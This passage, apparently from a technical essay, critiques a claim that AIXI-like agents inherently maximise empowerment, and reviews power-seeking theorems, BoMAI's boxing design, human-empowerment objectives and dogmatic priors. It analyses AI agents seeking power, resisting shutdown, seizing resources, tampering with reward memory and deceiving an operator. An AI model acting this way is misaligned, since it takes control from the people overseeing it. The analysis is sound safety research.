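If the divergence vanishes, the variational estimate equals the mutual information, but that information may be small. Shrinking the divergence improves only the decoder, which is one of the three things an agent can maximise in the name of empowerment. As AIXI's policy becomes more certain, the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes falls. With 10% reversals, it is 0.21 bits if AIXI takes action one 90% of the time, 0.02 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. Over longer stretches, the directed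 information is also zero for a deterministic agent, because its past observations already determine its actions. A perfect self-model of such an agent therefore gives a variational empowerment of zero bits.

Mylonas describes the policy of an agent that maximises empowerment as deterministic by definition, so that agent's actions carry no information either. Its empowerment is its potential influence, or what it could do. If Hayashi and Takahashi mean potential influence, the value is no longer zero. But potential influence depends on where the agent is and what its body and sensors can do, and improving ζ changes none of these.

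They also argue in words that maximising reward often requires states in which the agent can keep or expand its control. This is plausible for many environments, but it is the familiar argument that control helps an agent get reward, and it doesn't need the derivation. It also has exceptions, such as the reward maximiser that chooses a high-reward corridor with zero empowerment over a room with 2 bits of empowerment. In the corridor, Self-AIXI could predict itself perfectly and match AIXI's value, and its empowerment would still be zero.

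### Free energy and active inference

In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent has a model *P* of how hidden states *s* produce observations *o*. It also has a working belief *Q* about which state it is in. Its variational free energy is

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big) - \log_2 P(o).$$

The first part is the error in the agent's belief, and the second is its surprise at the observation. The agent can lower *F* by correcting its belief or by acting to get observations that are probable under its model.

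For planning, the usual quantity is expected free energy. Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* gives a standard form, in which the agent prefers plans with a low

$$G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(o)\big] - \text{expected information gain about hidden states}.$$

Here *P*(*o*) describes which observations the agent prefers. A designer can include reward by giving high-reward observations a high *P*(*o*), and Kiefer notes that in practice these preferences work much like a reward function. The information gain separately encourages curiosity.

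Hayashi and Takahashi claim that AIXI's way of choosing actions is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected free energy. But the free energy they write down is a different quantity:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{actions}, \text{outcomes})\,\|\,q(\text{actions}, \text{outcomes})\big),$$

where *p* describes AIXI's behaviour and its results, and *q* is the learning agent's model of them. The expression contains no preferences over observations. Reward affects it only through *p*, after AIXI has already used reward to choose its policy. The minimisation is also over the model *q*, whereas planning requires a minimisation over actions. Its lowest value is zero, which the agent reaches when *q* equals *p*. An agent that always took the worst action would reach the same minimum if it had an accurate model of itself. Minimising this quantity is a way of learning to predict AIXI, and doesn't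 explain why AIXI acts as it does.

Mutual information enters the argument's free energy through an unsound approximation. One can correctly score the joint model *q* by predicting the action and then the outcome from the action, or by predicting the outcome and then the action from the outcome. The approximation instead combines the prediction of the outcome from the action with the prediction of the action from the outcome, so it counts the link between action and outcome twice.

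In the faulty lamp example, if each button is pressed half the time and the model is perfect, the divergence should be zero. The approximation gives 0.47 bits for predicting the lamp from the button and −0.53 bits for the other part. It leaves out a constant of −0.47 bits, which doesn't affect the choice of *q*. Restoring the constant brings the total to −0.53 bits, but a KL divergence can't be negative. The 0.53-bit error is exactly the mutual information that the paper later identifies with empowerment.

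AIXI does not in general minimise the standard expected free energy, even when the preferences encode its reward. Suppose an agent prefers a lit lamp, with *P*(on) = 0.9 and *P*(off) = 0.1. It can press a reliable button or one that fails 10% of the time. It knows how both buttons work and can see the lamp.

| Button | Average of −log₂ *P*(*o*) | Information gain | Expected free energy *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
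| Reliable | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Fails 10% of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The active inference agent presses the faulty button because that makes the lamp come on exactly as often as its preferences specify. An AIXI rewarded for light presses the reliable button instead. Both agents press the same button once *P*(on) is above about 96%. More generally, the stronger an active inference agent's preferences are compared with the information at stake, the more it behaves like a reward maximiser.

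Curiosity also works differently in the two theories. AIXI explores when it expects information to bring more reward later, whereas an agent that minimises expected free energy values information for its own sake. For example, if every observation is equally preferred, reading the screen behind glass that shows an unknown number between 1 and 16 lowers *G* by 4 bits. The agent would read it even if that meant giving up another observation that it preferred up to 16 times as much. AIXI would have no reason to read a number that could never increase its reward.

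Kiefer offers better support for a link between empowerment and active inference, but also shows that the link is narrow. Expected free energy can be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how far a plan's likely outcomes diverge from those the agent prefers, and ambiguity is how unreliably observations reflect hidden states. Kiefer reports an earlier result by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. In that case, preferences make no difference to the agent's choice. For AIXI, this would mean setting aside reward, which is the only thing its rule maximises.

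Expected free energy differs from empowerment even when the agent has no preferences. It then depends on how much observations reveal about hidden states, whereas empowerment depends on how much they reveal about actions. To lower its expected free energy, such an agent will read the unknown number and ignore a switch it already understands, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Kiefer connects the two quantities by treating the agent's own plan as one of the unknowns and using a "generalised" free energy, which subtracts the entropy of the agent's distribution over plans. An agent that minimises this quantity keeps as many plans open as its preferences allow.

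This resembles Self-AIXI, which is also uncertain about its own policy. But Self-AIXI's uncertainty shrinks as it learns to predict itself, and its rule does not reward it for keeping several policies under consideration. If the link between active inference and empowerment depends on a reward for policy entropy, it does not carry over to Self-AIXI.

One formula in Kiefer's derivation is also wrong. It sets the mutual information between plans and observations equal to the entropy of the plans minus the uncertainty about the observation once the plan is known. If two buttons are wired to a dead lamp and pressed equally often, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, although the buttons have no effect. The correct formula subtracts the uncertainty about the *plan* once the *observation* is known, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The general comparison between the theories doesn't depend on this formula, but the derivation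 of separate drives towards knowledge and control does.

The objectives also lead to different behaviour in simulations. Mylonas compared agents in the same foraging world, each with one of three objectives, expected free energy, empowerment or maximum occupancy. The active inference agent, which minimised expected free energy, settled into a stable pattern that preserved its energy and gave it reliable observations.

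### What survives of the argument

A corrected version of the middle of the derivation is true. Let the agent build its decoder with Bayes' rule, from its self-model and an accurate model μ of how actions lead to outcomes:

$$q(a \mid o) = \frac{\zeta(a)\,\mu(o \mid a)}{\sum_b \zeta(b)\,\mu(o \mid b)}.$$

If π is the agent's own policy, the decoder's average error is then at most the error of the self-model:

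$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\zeta).$$

In the running example, with π = (0.9, 0.1) and ζ = (0.5, 0.5), the decoder's error is 0.21 bits and the self-model's is 0.53. As the self-model improves, both errors go to zero, and the variational estimate rises from 0.00 to the correct 0.21 bits.

This result does not depend on AIXI's policy or the off-policy condition. If the agent's own policy is on its list with a starting weight of 1/1,024, its expected errors in predicting itself add up to at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits over its whole life, so the errors must become small. The agent learns how much influence its actual behaviour has, but this does not make it seek more. If its behaviour is deterministic, the correct value for that influence is zero.

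To get an agent that seeks control, one can add a bonus for it openly. At step *t*, the agent takes the action that maximises

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) + \beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}(\text{next situation})\big],$$

where $\mathfrak{E}$ is empowerment in the original sense and $\beta_t$ falls towards zero. Hayashi and Takahashi come close to this idea when they suggest reducing the weight of "an empowerment term" over time so that external reward eventually dominates. It is the most useful reading of their proposal, and it avoids the problems with π* and with the sign of λ.

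Suppose an agent can spend each day at a machine that gives a reward of 0.6, or in a control room that gives a reward of 0.5 and offers 2 bits of empowerment. For simplicity, it compares only the current day's reward and bonus. If the bonus on day *t* is 1/*t* per bit, the agent prefers the control room for the first 19 days, is indifferent on day 20, and chooses the machine after that. It loses 1.9 in reward over the first 19 days, and its average loss per day goes to zero. With a constant bonus of 0.1 per bit, it would choose the control room every day.

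A fading bonus is compatible with the argument of Catt and colleagues, because their proof requires only that no single change of action could improve the agent's value by much. If an agent's sensor carries 8 bits and $\beta_t$ has fallen to 0.0001, the agent can lose at most 0.0008 in one step because of the bonus. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.01, that allows a total shortfall of about 0.02, which shrinks further as the bonus fades. The argument still requires that the agent's own policy is on its list and that the off-policy condition holds. The fading also doesn't undo earlier mistakes. If the control room door locked behind the agent on the first day, the agent would lose 0.1 a day forever.

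Such an agent seeks control for its own sake early on and stops once the bonus fades. The paper's title suggests the opposite order, in which empowerment reaches its maximum as the agent becomes more like AIXI.

A weaker reading requires no bonus and uses empowerment only to break ties in expected reward. An agent that breaks those ties in favour of more empowerment is still an AIXI, as is one that favours less. Hayashi and Takahashi give a similar example, in which two regions offer the same short-term reward but one gives the agent more control. They write that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent. But AIXI also counts later reward, so it would be indifferent only if it expected no net benefit from the extra control.

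### Later work

As of October 2026, the two researchers appear not to have published a reply to objections of this kind, and no one appears to have published a detailed critique of the derivation. Papers that cite their work include *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), which deals with exploration without external reward.

Hayashi (2025) has since stated the claim in a stronger form, in *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* ("The dilemma of AGI development"), slides for a talk to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Hayashi lists empowerment maximisation as part of Self-AIXI's reward function, says that an agent cannot reach AIXI without it, and bases a conclusion about obedience to users on that premise.

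The premise conflicts with the original paper's statement that Self-AIXI has no empowerment term when λ is zero. It also conflicts with Kim and Lee's results. Neither their near-optimal version of Self-AIXI nor their other agent, AIQI, has an empowerment term. They prove that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's standard, the best value in the mixture environment ξ, given a grain of truth and a low enough rate of random actions.

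## Power-seeking from reward and from intrinsic drives

Without a sound derivation of an intrinsic drive, any interest AIXI has in control must come from reward. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of this argument into theorems. The theorems cover worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the full state and follows the best possible policy.

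### Power as average attainable reward

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and being locked up takes power away. To put a number on this, they draw a reward for every state at random, find the best policy for those rewards, and average the result over all draws. They write their measure in capitals:

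$$\text{POWER}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(1-\gamma)\big(R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3) + \dots\big)\big]\Big].$$

Here *R* gives the reward of each state, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states that follow *s*. The formula leaves out the reward of *s* itself because the agent can no longer affect it. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average.

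Suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a hall. From the hall it can choose to run a factory or a greenhouse, but it can't switch afterward. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

We can assign three fixed rewards, 1, 0.6 and 0.1, to the outcomes in every possible way. The agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so its time in the hall doesn't matter.

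| Shutdown | Factory | Greenhouse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Button |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Button |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | Door |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | Door |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | Door |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | Door |

The door is the better choice in four of the six cases. This is what "most" means in the claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards.

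### The symmetry behind the theorem

The proof depends on a symmetry between the agent's options. The button leads only to shutdown. If one swaps the labels "shutdown" and "factory", that future becomes one the door also offers, so the door offers a copy of everything the button does, plus the greenhouse. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and factory then turns any case in which the button is better into a different case in which the door is better. For example, the first row of the table becomes the third. Since each case that favors the button has a matching case that favors the door, the button can't be better in more than half of the cases.

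This argument guarantees that at least half of the reward functions favor the door, but the share is often larger. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise the guarantee to three quarters for a small example world. With *n* lasting alternatives to shutdown and no tied rewards, the share that favors avoiding shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1). They suggest that dying immediately in Pac-Man may be optimal for only one in a million reward functions.

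For an agent that discounts the future, the copy has to match whole paths step by step, and few realistic worlds are that regular. The version for long-run average reward applies more widely because only the situations where the agent can settle have to match. A completely short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, has no tendency to seek power because it compares only the next states, and with random rewards either could be better.

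The best policy does not necessarily seek POWER. Suppose the north door of a house leads to a room where the agent can stay or go on to a corridor, and the east door leads straight to that corridor. The corridor leads to two more rooms, and the agent can settle in either. With random rewards and a discount factor near 1, the north room has a POWER of 3/4 and the corridor 2/3. But the agent should go north only if the north room is the best of the three places to settle, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, going north only delays its arrival at a better room. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with a counterexample that has the same probabilities and POWER values.

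### How POWER differs from empowerment

In the hall, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, and after shutdown it has none, so the two measures agree. They can disagree because POWER depends on which goals are likely. If shutdown were certain to be the only rewarded state, it would have the highest possible POWER but still zero empowerment.

POWER also uses the agent's discount factor, whereas empowerment needs a separately chosen horizon. Suppose a tram has to move at every step, and can go from the depot to any of four terminal stops but from each stop only back to the depot. The driver's empowerment at the depot is 2 bits for every odd horizon and zero for every even one, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. With random rewards, POWER at the depot does converge as the discount factor approaches 1. Its limit is 0.65, the average of the expected reward at the depot (0.5) and at the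 best of the four stops (0.8).

POWER measures what an agent could achieve with perfect planning, which may be far more than it can work out how to achieve. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of lottery ticket would win, but nobody would say that ticket buyers therefore have the power to win. They offer a second version of POWER that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. Suppose the left room has two outcomes that are easy to find, and the right room has one easy outcome and two that each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. A perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Under the second version, an agent that hasn't found those actions has a POWER of only 1/2 on the right, so it gains power by going left. Channel capacity has no such correction, so Cannell suggested one for empowerment.

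### From useful power to catastrophic power

The theorems matter for AI safety because they seem to support an argument that advanced AI would take power from humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims in that argument: that power may help with many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power but don't usually try to wipe out all their rivals.

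Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they present the step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources as a conjecture. Their theorem shows only that, for most rearrangements of a reward function, a perfect planner would avoid ending up in the shutdown state.

Thorstad also objects that the vote counts all rearrangements equally, although designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The factory example shows one reason. If the designers gave shutdown the highest reward, the agent would press the button at once and never do any work. They need it to prefer the factory until somebody asks it to stop, and to prefer shutdown after that. The three rewards in the table cannot express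 that change in preference, so picking a different row would not solve the problem.

Thorstad's most original objection is that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If there are ten dream states alongside the factory and the greenhouse, a dream state has the highest reward in ten out of twelve cases. Most reward functions then favour Dreamland, although the agent is as harmless there as when it is off.

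Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. If it wouldn't, designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The first half is convincing, but the second is weaker, because an agent trained to run a factory would stay out of Dreamland however many states Dreamland had. Designers don't choose rewards at random, which counts against both the theorem and this remedy.

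Another objection is that the theorems describe agents with no moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad compares this to counting the ways of treating an old lady. Helping her is only one option, and many of the others are bad, but a decent person is still likely to help. He adds that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. But understanding alone would not be enough, because AIXI could predict perfectly which acts people would condemn and still give those predictions no weight unless condemnation affected its reward.

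The informal argument for power-seeking doesn't depend on the theorems. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) relies on the claim that agents that plan strategically have reasons to gain and keep power because it helps them pursue their objectives. That claim doesn't require counting reward functions, but it doesn't establish how strong those reasons are.

### Random desires and comparisons of power

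In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine what an agent with random desires would do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires or give it more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support fears of catastrophe weakly at best.

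The bias against chance can be small. Suppose an agent can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. If the values it assigns to the five outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the certain outcome is the best choice about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. A coin flip's value is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be extreme.

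Gallow also proved that for any two particular options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is compatible with instrumental convergence. Suppose ten complete plans are equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with building a power station. The agent should then build the power station nine times out of ten. The proof also assumes that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another, whereas under most real goals, similar outcomes have similar value.

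In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because one often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between a fortune and a large group of loyal friends, each of which makes possible some things that the other doesn't. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since an agent that can bring about nearly anything no longer faces such trade-offs.

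The theorems don't cover AIXI, because its worlds need not have finitely many states and it doesn't see the full state. They also count rearranged rewards equally, which resembles using a special reference machine that gives every environment and its reward-reversed version the same weight. An ordinary Solomonoff prior doesn't guarantee this. A more direct argument about AIXI doesn't average over goals. If someone else can lower or stop the reward, an agent that maximises it has a reason to remove their influence, as long as the attempt is likely enough to succeed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward.

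### Two regions with the same reward today

Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their second source of power-seeking, an intrinsic drive for control, with two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. They explain that an agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control because it offers more potential for discovering valuable strategies. But that is a reason to want control as a means, and AIXI has the same reason.

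To see when the two motives lead to different decisions, suppose the choice of region is permanent and the discount factor is 0.9. The low-control region has one machine, which gives a reward of 0.5 every day. The high-control region has four machines, which provide 2 bits of empowerment and each give a reward of 0.5 today. The table compares AIXI with an agent that also gets a daily bonus for each bit of empowerment.

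| What happens after today | AIXI chooses | Agent with a bonus chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four machines gets a new, fixed reward between 0 and 1 | High control (0.77 against 0.50) | High control |
| All machines keep giving 0.5 | Either | High control |
| All machines keep giving 0.5, but the high-control region charges 0.01 a day | Low control | High control, if the bonus is above 0.005 per bit |

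In the first row, AIXI expects to use the best of the four machines from tomorrow, which will give 0.8 on average. An observer who saw both agents choose the high-control region could not tell which one wanted control for its own sake. The second row doesn't settle this either, because AIXI might break the tie the same way. The observer can tell the agents apart only when there is a charge for useless control.

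Even an agent's willingness to give up reward for control can wrongly suggest an intrinsic drive. The third row assumes that AIXI is certain the rewards will stay the same. If it saw more than about a 4% chance of the change in the first row, it would give up 0.01 a day to be prepared. An experiment that tests for an intrinsic drive therefore has to make the agent give up more reward for control than it could expect to gain from it, and the experimenter has to know what the agent expects.

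The agent with the bonus seeks control because its designer rewarded it for having control, so its behaviour is not evidence of a hidden drive in universal intelligence. But the difference in motive matters for preventing power-seeking. A designer can remove AIXI's interest in a particular kind of control by ensuring that it brings no extra reward, but this has no effect on an agent that gets a bonus for control itself.

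### The curious scientist

Hayashi and Takahashi warn that their concerns apply even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity. Apart from its other faults, their derivation cannot support this warning because it is about an agent that maximises reward. They also describe reducing uncertainty and keeping options open as a single drive, although an agent can want either without the other.

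A better argument for the warning treats control as a means to information. Suppose an AI scientist has ten days and learns 1 bit a day with its own equipment. It could spend two days taking over a telescope and then learn 4 bits a day. It would learn 32 bits with the telescope and only 10 without it, so it has a strong reason to take the telescope. The fact that other astronomers are using the telescope makes no difference to the AI unless its objective also includes respect for property.

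The same reasoning applies to electricity, computing power and staying switched on. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. Their theorem does not cover curiosity directly, because in it each state has a fixed reward, whereas how informative an observation is depends on what the agent already knows.

A curious agent would still differ from one that seeks control. It would run an experiment that destroyed its laboratory if it would learn more that way than by keeping the laboratory, whereas a control-seeking agent would refuse.

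How much equipment the curious agent wants also depends on how much it has left to learn. If only 8 bits remained, the scientist could learn them all in eight days with its own equipment. With ten days available and no preference for learning sooner, it would gain nothing by taking the telescope. The warning is therefore most serious for an agent that has a huge amount to learn before a deadline, or one that discounts later discoveries.

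In a blog post about their paper, the two researchers claim that agents like AIXI unavoidably seek power, which is stronger than the paper's claim that the pursuit of empowerment "often manifests" as power-seeking. AIXI would be a counterexample if it knew that a corridor without options yielded more reward than a room with many, because it would take the corridor. The researchers also suggest that a truth-seeking AI might acquire laboratory equipment and computing power to have more possible actions. A curious agent would want them for the discoveries they make possible, and would have no use for extra actions that taught it nothing.

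### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

If an agent seeks power only as a means, one response is to make power useless to it. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter apply this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. BoMAI works in episodes of limited length and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward.

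The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button that opens the door, but this first ends the episode and sets all its remaining rewards to 0. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, it has already received every reward it cares about. BoMAI may know how to take over a company or a power station, but it has no reason to, because doing so would come too late to increase its reward.

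BoMAI learns from a human mentor much as Mentee does, except that the mentor takes over for whole episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI, like Mentee, eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, provided its priors give nonzero probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

BoMAI's designers point out a weakness in it. The agent has to believe that outside events can't change its current reward, but it may suspect that its real reward is a number in the computer's memory, which someone outside could later alter on its behalf. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the intended one does.

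To rule it out, the designers penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's starting weight by a factor β below 1. With β = 1/2, a theory that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Simulating both the room and the outside world should take more cells than simulating the room alone, so the agent should come to prefer theories in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends. Proving this requires assuming that every sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true theory. The designers report that better-performing programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this evidence is only loosely related to the assumption.

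A harsh penalty also slows learning. Suppose β is 0.01 and the true theory of the room needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one. Other things being equal, the agent needs about 6,600 bits of evidence before it prefers the true theory.

The main objection is that the safety guarantee holds only in the limit. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless theories approaches 1, but the theorem does not specify when this will happen. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* offers only informal reasons for expecting the early period to be safe. For example, the agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, perhaps before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans for it.

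BoMAI still has an incentive to seek control inside the room, including over the operator. It gains reward by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not those answers are correct. Its designers think people can fix such deception by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. But an operator might act on a wrong answer after leaving the room, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent the damage.

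Adding an empowerment bonus could undo BoMAI's design if the calculation of empowerment extended past the end of the episode, because the agent would again have a reason to use the operator to gain influence outside. If the calculation stopped when the episode ended, control of the outside world would still be worthless to BoMAI.

### Giving the control to people

Another response, like Cannell's, is to have the agent seek control for humans rather than for itself. Yuqing Du and colleagues had already proposed in 2020 that an AI assistant should increase a person's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite this and related work as evidence that maximising human empowerment produces helpful behaviour. They also cite a study of a two-player game in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an adversary, so a sign error in the objective would be dangerous.

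The main objection, raised by Cannell's critics, is that people often have to give up options to get what they want. A traveller at a station with trains to four cities has 2 bits of empowerment, but none after boarding a train until it arrives. An assistant that maximised the traveller's empowerment over that period would have a reason to keep them from boarding any train.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a more elaborate objective in 2025. They measure human power by how well people could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, which is closer to POWER than to channel capacity. Their measure allows for people's limited rationality, so options that a person couldn't work out how to use add little to that person's measured power. It also gives more weight to people who have little power. The AI maximises this quantity "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing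 the highest.

An AI with this objective would still have to decide how to trade one person's power against another's. Suppose it adds up the square roots of people's power, and it can lower one person's power from 0.9 to 0.6 while raising another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum of the square roots rises from 1.26 to 1.32, so the AI favours the change even though total power falls and the first person may object. People would disagree about whether that result is good, but the choice of formula determines it in advance.

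The more serious objection is that the AI could often raise human power further if it had more resources. It therefore has the usual instrumental reason to acquire them, and to resist shutdown if it believes people would have less power without its help. But people's ability to switch it off is also part of their power, so the objective gives it a reason to preserve that ability. Which reason is stronger depends on how much that ability counts in the measure of human power, compared with everything else the AI could do for people while it stays on.

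## What the idealised assumptions allow one to conclude about real systems

Hayashi and Takahashi state three idealised assumptions at the end of their paper: the true environment has some weight in the agent's prior, the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can approximate empowerment. Their argument also needs unlisted assumptions about the choice of prior, the time available and the boundary between the agent and its world.

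### What fails without the stated assumptions

An agent that gives the true environment no weight may never learn what its own actions do. Suppose a lamp has an "on" and an "off" button that swap functions after every press. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the buttons work as labelled 90% of the time or that they work in reverse 90% of the time, and starts with even odds. The first press works as labelled, which moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. The agent now expects the second press to work as labelled too, but it works in reverse, which moves the odds back to even. This cycle repeats forever. The agent's subjective empowerment alternates between zero and 0.32 bits, while an agent that knew the rule would have 1 bit at every press.

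AIXI would learn the rule, because a short program can describe swapping after every press. A trained neural network has no list of candidate worlds that anyone could inspect, so nobody can confirm that it gives weight to the world it will encounter. Without that weight, the agent is not guaranteed to earn near-optimal reward or estimate its own control correctly.

Unlimited computing power makes the agent universal. A finite program can come close to AIXI in principle, as Leike and Hutter prove with a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 90 makes up less than 1% of the total value, so 90 steps are enough for most purposes. But even with only two possible percepts per step, the table needs about 10²⁷ entries, and filling them in requires running AIXI. Real systems approximate AIXI far more crudely, if at all,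 and no theorem establishes which of its traits they keep. Foresight may be among the first traits lost, and an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek control that benefits it only at the tenth step.

The assumption that the agent can approximate empowerment is strange in this argument, because the agent would never have to estimate empowerment if becoming more like AIXI maximised it automatically. The assumption matters for an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus, because if its estimate is poor, the agent seeks whatever raises the estimate, which may have little to do with control.

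### A prior that dictates behaviour

Even if every environment has some weight, AIXI's behaviour can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises more than a small amount of reward, ε. They call it the dogmatic prior, and it works by threatening the agent. Take an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent obeys π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first disobedient action. The new mixture is

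$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Suppose π is "never open the door", ε is 0.01, and the agent expects a reward of 0.3 per step if it leaves the door shut. The threat ν has 99% of the weight. Even if ξ predicted the maximum reward behind the door forever, opening it would be worth at most 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. The agent therefore leaves the door shut and never tests the threat. Since ν and ξ predict the same percepts until the door opens, the weight of ν stays at 99%. The agent may still be right about everything it sees, because AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows.

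The same construction could punish an agent for failing to take over every computer within reach, so neither power-seeking nor restraint is characteristic of AIXI as such. On a suitable reference machine, "do nothing" even comes within ε of the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. This is a serious problem for any claim about what universal agents do, because the dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a weight above zero and so meets the first of Hayashi and Takahashi's assumptions.

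Despite the threat, the agent may stop following π when π's expected future reward falls below ε. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that cares only about its next reward as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". They cite an earlier theorem showing that an agent that becomes ever more farsighted eventually does as well as possible in worlds where states are observable and no mistake is permanent. Shrinking the list of environments doesn't necessarily help, though. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to lists that don't contain the mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that has much more weight and punishes disobedience.

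The dogmatic machine's prior is hard to dismiss as the product of a perverse reference machine, because the machine does fairly well by a common standard of reasonableness: programs can be translated between it and an ordinary machine without becoming much longer. With ε = 0.01, translating a program from the ordinary machine adds only 7 bits. Translating in the other direction mainly adds a description of π and ε, which is short for a rule like "never open the door". Leike and Hutter add that the standard doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reference machine, since somebody still has to choose the ordinary one.

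Another of their priors is the indifference prior. In its simplest version, the agent has two actions and believes that a separate coin toss at each of the first *m* steps determines whether its action is swapped for the other one. Under these beliefs, its percepts during those steps are independent of its actions, so its subjective empowerment is exactly zero for the whole period, however much real control it has. Unlike in the building with swapped buttons, experimenting doesn't help, because each step has its own coin toss. If the agent cares only about the first *m* steps, every policy is optimal. The machine that defines this prior is harder to defend as natural, since translating a program for it takes *m* extra bits.

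A trained network's architecture and training data play a role similar to the prior's. Predicting whether a particular system will seek control requires studying both, because describing the system as "approximately AIXI" is not enough.

### How long the limit can take

Both convergence claims in Hayashi and Takahashi's paper, one about value and one about the KL divergence, describe what happens as time goes to infinity. Either claim would be true even if the gap it concerns stayed at its maximum for a trillion steps before disappearing.

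Some theorems also limit the total error, such as Self-AIXI's total error in predicting its own actions, but this may not help much in practice. Suppose the shortest program for Self-AIXI's policy is a billion bits long, or 125 megabytes, and the policy's starting weight is 2 to the power of minus a billion. The bound then allows an error of 1 bit at every step for a billion steps. At one step per second, an agent with two actions could predict its own actions no better than by guessing for about 32 years. It might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

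Many deployed agents start each run from the same trained network and stop after hours or days, so a theorem about one endless run may describe a stage that none of them reaches. This also weakens reassuring results, such as the proof that the boxed agent BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless theories.

### An agent inside its world

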